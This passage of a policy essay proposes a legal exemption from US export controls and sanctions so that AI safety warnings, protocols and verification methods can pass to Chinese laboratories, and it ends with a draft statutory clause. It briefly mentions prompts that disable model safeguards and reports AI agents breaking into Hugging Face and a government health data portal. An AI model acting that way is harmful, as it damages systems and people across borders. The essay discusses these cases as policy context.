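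Each revision made the recipient's identity less important. Committees often do not know which companies their participants work for. WTTL's *Standards Export Control Rule Published* quotes a speaker, apparently a Commerce official, as saying that companies sometimes don't know who will be at the table until they arrive. In Export Compliance Daily's *US Export Controls Contributing to Proliferation of Chinese Tech Standards, Industry Says* (2021), the chipmaker Qualcomm called the Huawei-only rule "narrowly worded" and "ambiguous". ANSI, which coordinates American standards work, asked the Commerce Department to cover every listed body so that companies would not have to check them one by one.

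In 2024 the department stopped naming recipients and defined the exemption by activity. Qualifying technology and software are now "not subject to" the export regulations when someone releases them to develop or apply a standard. The department took more than five years after Huawei's listing to adopt this definition.

The rule has three limits that matter for AI:

- It covers mainly technology that is not on the control list or that the government controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, plus some encryption and, since October 2024, some spacecraft items. The speaker quoted by WTTL said the department kept to "pretty low-level technology" to avoid leaks.
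- The standard must be public already, or the participants must intend to publish it.
- The definition does not mention other exchanges of information between members. One organisation told the department that it was losing time-sensitive information about cyber incidents and vulnerabilities because this kind of sharing did not count as standards work.

Little is known about the rule's effect. Of the nine relevant comments the department received on the 2022 version, six said that export controls were still discouraging American participation, and one said that the revision had made compliance easier. The department expected the 2024 version to help the others, but nobody appears to have measured whether American engineers returned to the committees. Some organisations seem to rely on the rule, since the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* explains how to use it.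 The rule has also survived a change of president, and in August 2026 it was still in the regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office.

AI laboratories could already use this rule. If American and Chinese engineers worked together on a public standard for reporting AI incidents, the Americans could share low-level unpublished information for that purpose, even with a laboratory on the Entity List. The rule also covers "applying" a published standard, so a company might argue that a warning sent in the standard's format is exempt too. A cautious lawyer would probably want the department to confirm that before the company sent one.

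### The legal form

The drafter first has to choose an instrument, because that choice decides which restrictions the exemption can lift and who can end it.

| Form | What it can lift | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council resolution | UN sanctions | Nine members, if no permanent member objects |
| Agreement between two governments | Usually nothing, until each changes its own law | Either government |
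| OFAC general license | American financial sanctions | OFAC |
| Commerce Department regulation | American export controls, including the Entity List | The Commerce Department |
| Act of Congress | All of these American restrictions | Congress, normally with the president's signature |

A UN Security Council resolution would have few restrictions to lift between the United States and China. An agreement between the two governments could cover both ends of an exchange, but either side could use it as leverage in an unrelated dispute. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September 2026 summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

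In domestic law, the exemption could be a regulation, which like OFAC's licenses is quick to issue and repeal, or a statute, which is slow to pass but hard to undo. The 2024 standards rule took effect the day the department published it, with no prior comment period, because Congress has exempted such export rules from the usual procedure.

The best course is probably for Commerce and OFAC to issue a regulation and a general license with identical wording, and for Congress to enact that wording once companies have used it. Congress has already excluded personal communication from the president's emergency economic powers, so such a statute would have a precedent. China would need a matching rule, perhaps modelled on its 2024 exemption for data from academic cooperation.

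### Separating safety from capability

AI safety research can produce a better AI system, whereas an aid convoy's flour cannot be turned into a better weapon. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answers people preferred. Developers use this method to make models refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes them more useful.

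In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examine four risks of working with a rival and assess them in four areas of research. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

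They judge two of the areas, verification and writing protocols, less challenging. Verification means checking a claim already made, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Writing protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, is less challenging because it mostly puts into words what both sides already know. They consider shared infrastructure and evaluations harder. Computers bought for safety experiments can also train models, and a test of dangerous abilities may reveal what a government knows about weapons.

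Evaluations can also raise capability, because testers look for ways to draw out a model's best performance. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and which some developers now build into their products. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that a developer could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. It also warns about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers pursue it largely to make AI safer, but in a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs that were no safer.

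An exemption defined by purpose, such as "research intended to improve safety", would cover nearly everything in the last two paragraphs, because the researchers meant well. One defined by effect, such as "research that does not raise capability", would require a company lawyer to predict what a rival's engineers will do with an idea. The most practical option is a list of what people may exchange and a second list of what they may not. OFAC took a similar approach when it named the kinds of payment that may go to a listed group.

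| Material | What a rival could gain | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about a defect, with steps to reproduce it | A more reliable model | Exempt |
| Safety protocols and incident definitions | Very little | Exempt |
| Methods for verifying claims | Some insight into hardware and security | Exempt, without hardware designs |
| Unpublished interpretability findings | Possibly a more efficient design | Not exempt, unless needed to repair a defect |
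| Techniques for drawing out peak performance | A direct improvement | Not exempt |
| Confidential tests for weapons or hacking skills | Training material and a measure of progress | Not exempt |
| Model weights and training code | The model itself, or the means to make one | Not exempt |

"Model weights" are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

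The lists still leave hard cases, such as the fix the American engineers want to send with their warning about a broken safeguard. If the fix is a filter that blocks the prompt, it belongs in the first row. If it is a recipe for retraining the model, it might also improve the model at other tasks, so the company should leave it out or apply for a license.

Treasury Secretary Bessent hopes to exchange AI testing practices with China, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. These practices belong to the harder area of evaluations. Discussing how to run a test, such as how many testers to use and when to stop a release, could fit the exemption, but sharing the questions in a test for bioweapons skills would not.

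### The security objection

Suppose the exemption works as intended, and American engineers send Chinese laboratories a hundred warnings a year without revealing any trade secrets. Every flaw the laboratories fix makes a Chinese model more dependable. An army will hesitate to use a model that a stranger can hijack with a prompt, so each warning gives the Chinese army one less reason to wait. On this view, no safety research is harmless, because safety is part of what makes a model usable. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that developers could repurpose safety advances to make a system more suitable for deployment.

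The comparison with aid also supports the objection. An armed group that collects a 40-dollar toll gains only 40 dollars, whereas a technical insight can improve every later model and cannot be taken back. The Security Council relied on checks after the event for aid, but here they would come too late. The leading country would probably also give away more than it received. VOA quotes McGuire as saying that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so even small gains might matter.

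Warnings do help the recipient, but the objection depends on a Chinese laboratory holding back a flawed model until somebody repairs it. Some laboratories already publish their models, and a criminal could exploit a broken safeguard in one of them to attack an American hospital. Barring American engineers from reporting the defect would not prevent such an attack.

American engineers can already publish the same warning where the Chinese army can read it, so the exemption mainly lets them tell the affected company privately first.

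Governments have made this kind of trade before. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how American warheads worked. But officials chose that one technology and approved its release, so the example supports sharing safety technology with a rival more than it supports letting private engineers decide what to share.

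The reply is convincing for warnings and public protocols. It is weaker for verification, which may reveal something about chips or data centres. It fails for tests of weapons skills, because the test could help a rival build the weapons both sides fear. The joint pathogen test described at the beginning would therefore still need case-by-case approval. This is a loss, but a smaller one than it seems, because two government institutes that want the test can ask their own governments to license it.

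### Actors and restrictions

Resolution 2664 relies on a list of actors, but AI safety has no register comparable to the UN's aid plans. A drafter could list the leading companies and government institutes, but the list would soon be out of date, and the engineer who finds the next defect may work at a university or independently. The history of the standards rule is another reason not to name recipients. It would be better to let anyone send a warning to anyone and rely on the limits on content.

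The exemption should exclude only the other state's armed forces and intelligence services. Excluding everyone with alleged military links would also shut out the Beijing academy and perhaps other laboratories that need warnings.

The exemption should also lift more than one kind of restriction. Resolution 2664 applies only to asset freezes, but a warning to a Chinese laboratory could break export controls, financial sanctions or both. The text should not override secrecy law, since few legislators would vote for an exemption that let people send classified information abroad. Visas are better handled separately, because officials decide them person by person and weigh many other factors.

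The exemption should cover future restrictions by default, including restored ones, to avoid a dispute like the one over the Iran sanctions. The drafter should also require any later law that narrows the exemption to name it, so that Congress cannot narrow it by accident in a long, unrelated bill.

### Ending and safeguards

A standing exemption has no end date, but a president is unlikely to sign one that leaves him powerless if a laboratory abuses it. The exemption should still be harder to override than the protection for donated food and medicine, which presidents routinely override.

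It would be safer to put an end date on suspensions than on the exemption itself. The president could suspend the exemption for one named recipient after publishing a finding of misuse, but the suspension would lapse after a couple of months unless Congress extended it. Warnings of imminent harm should stay legal even during a suspension, because they are most valuable when relations are bad.

Companies will also need a simple way to show that they followed the rules, or they will refuse lawful exchanges, much as banks refuse lawful aid payments. Under a safe harbor, a sender that keeps a copy of the message and notifies the government soon afterwards would face no penalty for an honest mistake about what the exemption covers. Officials would then see what is leaving the country without having to approve it first.

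The notice requirement may make a Chinese laboratory hesitate to discuss its defects with an American company, which would have to report the conversation to Washington. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the durability of the official incident channel would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. As a compromise, the sender could report only the date, the recipient and the general subject, and officials could ask for the message itself if they suspected abuse.

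### An illustrative clause

The clause below is written as an American statute. The periods are placeholders that a legislature would have to settle.

> 1. Any person may take part in an AI safety exchange with a foreign person. No United States export control or economic sanction prohibits the exchange, and no agency may penalise or obstruct it.
> 2. An AI safety exchange means giving or receiving information that is necessary to:
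>    - warn of a defect or incident in an AI system that has caused or could cause serious harm, or reproduce or repair the defect;
>    - write or apply a safety protocol that the participants have published or intend to publish; or
>    - verify a claim about how someone trained, tested or uses an AI system.
>
>    It includes meeting for these purposes and paying the ordinary costs of the meeting. Serious harm means death, serious injury, major economic loss or unauthorised access to computer systems.
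> 3. An AI safety exchange does not include model weights, training code, hardware, hardware designs, methods whose main use is to raise a model's performance, or test material that would help someone make a weapon or attack a computer system, except what is necessary to reproduce a defect in the recipient's own system. It does not include anything given to armed forces or an intelligence service.
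> 4. Paragraph 1 applies to every restriction that the United States imposes, renews or restores, before or after this section takes effect, unless an Act of Congress names this section and provides otherwise.
> 5. The President may suspend paragraph 1 for a named recipient by publishing a finding that the recipient has misused it. The suspension ends after 60 days unless Congress extends it. The suspension does not apply to a warning of imminent serious harm.
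> 6. A sender of unpublished information must keep a copy for five years and, within ten days, notify the Secretary of Commerce of the date, recipient and subject. A sender who does so and reasonably believed that this section covered the exchange is not liable for a mistake.

The definition of serious harm is based on the incidents that experts expect governments to report. According to VOA, Triolo gave the example of an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

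The exception in paragraph 3 is needed because a prompt that disables a safeguard is also a tool for attacking the model. Without it, the clause would let a company warn a laboratory about a weakness but not send the prompt that proves it. The exception covers only the recipient's own system, so a company could not use it to send a laboratory a collection of attacks on other people's models.

"Necessary" is still vague, as it is in Resolution 2664, and so is "main use". The safe harbor makes this less of a problem because it protects a sender who misjudges a borderline case, as long as the judgment was reasonable. It would not protect a company that sends its competitor a training manual and calls it a repair.

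### What aid had and AI safety lacks

The humanitarian exemption built on decades-old law. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, states at war must let certain medical supplies and food through to civilians, subject to conditions, and an impartial body such as the Red Cross may offer its services. Diplomats who argued for Resolution 2664 could say that sanctions were obstructing aid that states had long agreed to allow. No treaty gives an engineer a comparable right to warn a foreign laboratory. The nearest text is the non-binding Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which the United States, China and other countries agreed that many AI risks are "best addressed through international cooperation".

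Aid also had institutions that governments knew. The World Food Programme had delivered food for decades before 2022, and governments could look up how it spent its money. AI safety's government institutes are only a few years old, and its scientific meetings have no official standing. This is another reason for the clause to define activities instead of organisations. It also makes the clause harder to pass, since legislators would have to trust whoever finds a defect.

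The widest gap is in evidence. Aid groups spent over a decade collecting cases of blocked payments and delayed shipments, and the Afghan crisis then showed the problem on a national scale. There is much less evidence for AI. The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) predicted that the Beijing academy's listing would make international work on AI risks harder. The organisation that complained of losing news about cyber vulnerabilities described an actual loss of a similar kind, but it gave no count and was not discussing AI.

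The AI incidents of 2026 fill only part of this gap. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and that Australia blamed an OpenAI agent for breaching a government health data portal. These cases show that AI systems can do damage across borders, but not that a sanction or an export control ever stopped someone from giving a warning. Supporters of an exemption could start collecting that evidence now by asking companies to record each safety message their lawyers delayed or blocked, and for how long.

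AI safety exchanges have some advantages over aid. A warning usually needs no bank, truck or checkpoint. A government that allows such warnings also protects its own citizens, whereas a donor government mostly helps people elsewhere. Because the clause mainly covers information, a company can use it within minutes. These advantages make a narrow exemption worth trying before a decade of harm has been documented, but they don't justify one as broad as Resolution 2664.

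### Three tests of the clause

Suppose an American company and a laboratory in Shanghai have spent a year writing a public protocol for reporting AI incidents. On Monday the Commerce Department puts the laboratory on the Entity List, and OFAC freezes its American assets. On Tuesday the company's engineers find a prompt that disables the safeguards on both the company's and the laboratory's models.

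Under present law, the standards rule would let the company keep working on the protocol without breaching export controls. But that rule does not lift the asset freeze, and the private warning would probably need a license. Paragraph 4 of the clause covers both new restrictions, so the engineers could send the prompt and a filter that blocks it on Tuesday evening and notify Commerce the following week. They still could not lend the laboratory a server or send it a confidential set of hacking tests.

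The clause works here, except perhaps for payments. If the company also wants to pay 300 dollars for a seat at the laboratory's next workshop, it can do so legally, but its bank may see the new listing and refuse the payment. The company would do better to hold the workshop online or pay a host that is not listed.

A president could revoke the exemption in an emergency. If Chinese and American ships collided near Taiwan, for example, the president might declare a national emergency and order an end to all technical contact with China.

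If the exemption exists only in a regulation and a general license, the agencies can end it immediately by publishing a change. They might allow a short wind-down period, as OFAC did for academic exchanges with Iran, but nothing would oblige them to. A promise of advance notice in the regulation would help little, because the agency that made it could amend it.

If Congress has enacted the clause, the president cannot revoke it alone. He can suspend it for named laboratories that have misused it, but a collision at sea is not misuse by a laboratory. He could still stop the exchange in other ways, such as classifying information the government controls, refusing visas, or telling companies with large defence contracts that he expects them to stop. He might also claim that the Constitution lets him override the statute in a crisis. A court could take months to decide, and many companies would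 stay silent in the meantime.

So a statute protects the exemption much better than a regulation does, but mainly for people willing to rely on it against the president's wishes. An independent researcher might send the warning anyway, but a company that sells software to the Pentagon probably wouldn't.

**The other government forbids its researchers to attend.** Two weeks before a meeting in Singapore on verification methods, Beijing tells its scientists not to go. The American participants are still free to attend, but half the expected participants are missing.

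No American law can stop China from blocking a trip. A matching Chinese exemption might help if a ministry had blocked the trip by applying an ordinary export rule, but not if the country's leaders had decided to end the contact. China could still refuse under a bilateral agreement, though refusing would be more embarrassing.

The clause has no condition of reciprocity, so the American engineers can still send a warning to Shanghai during the ban, even if nobody there is allowed to answer. Letting Americans share information only while China allows its own researchers to do the same would give Beijing a reason to adopt a matching rule. But it would also let Beijing suspend an American company's right to report a defect by keeping Chinese scientists at home.
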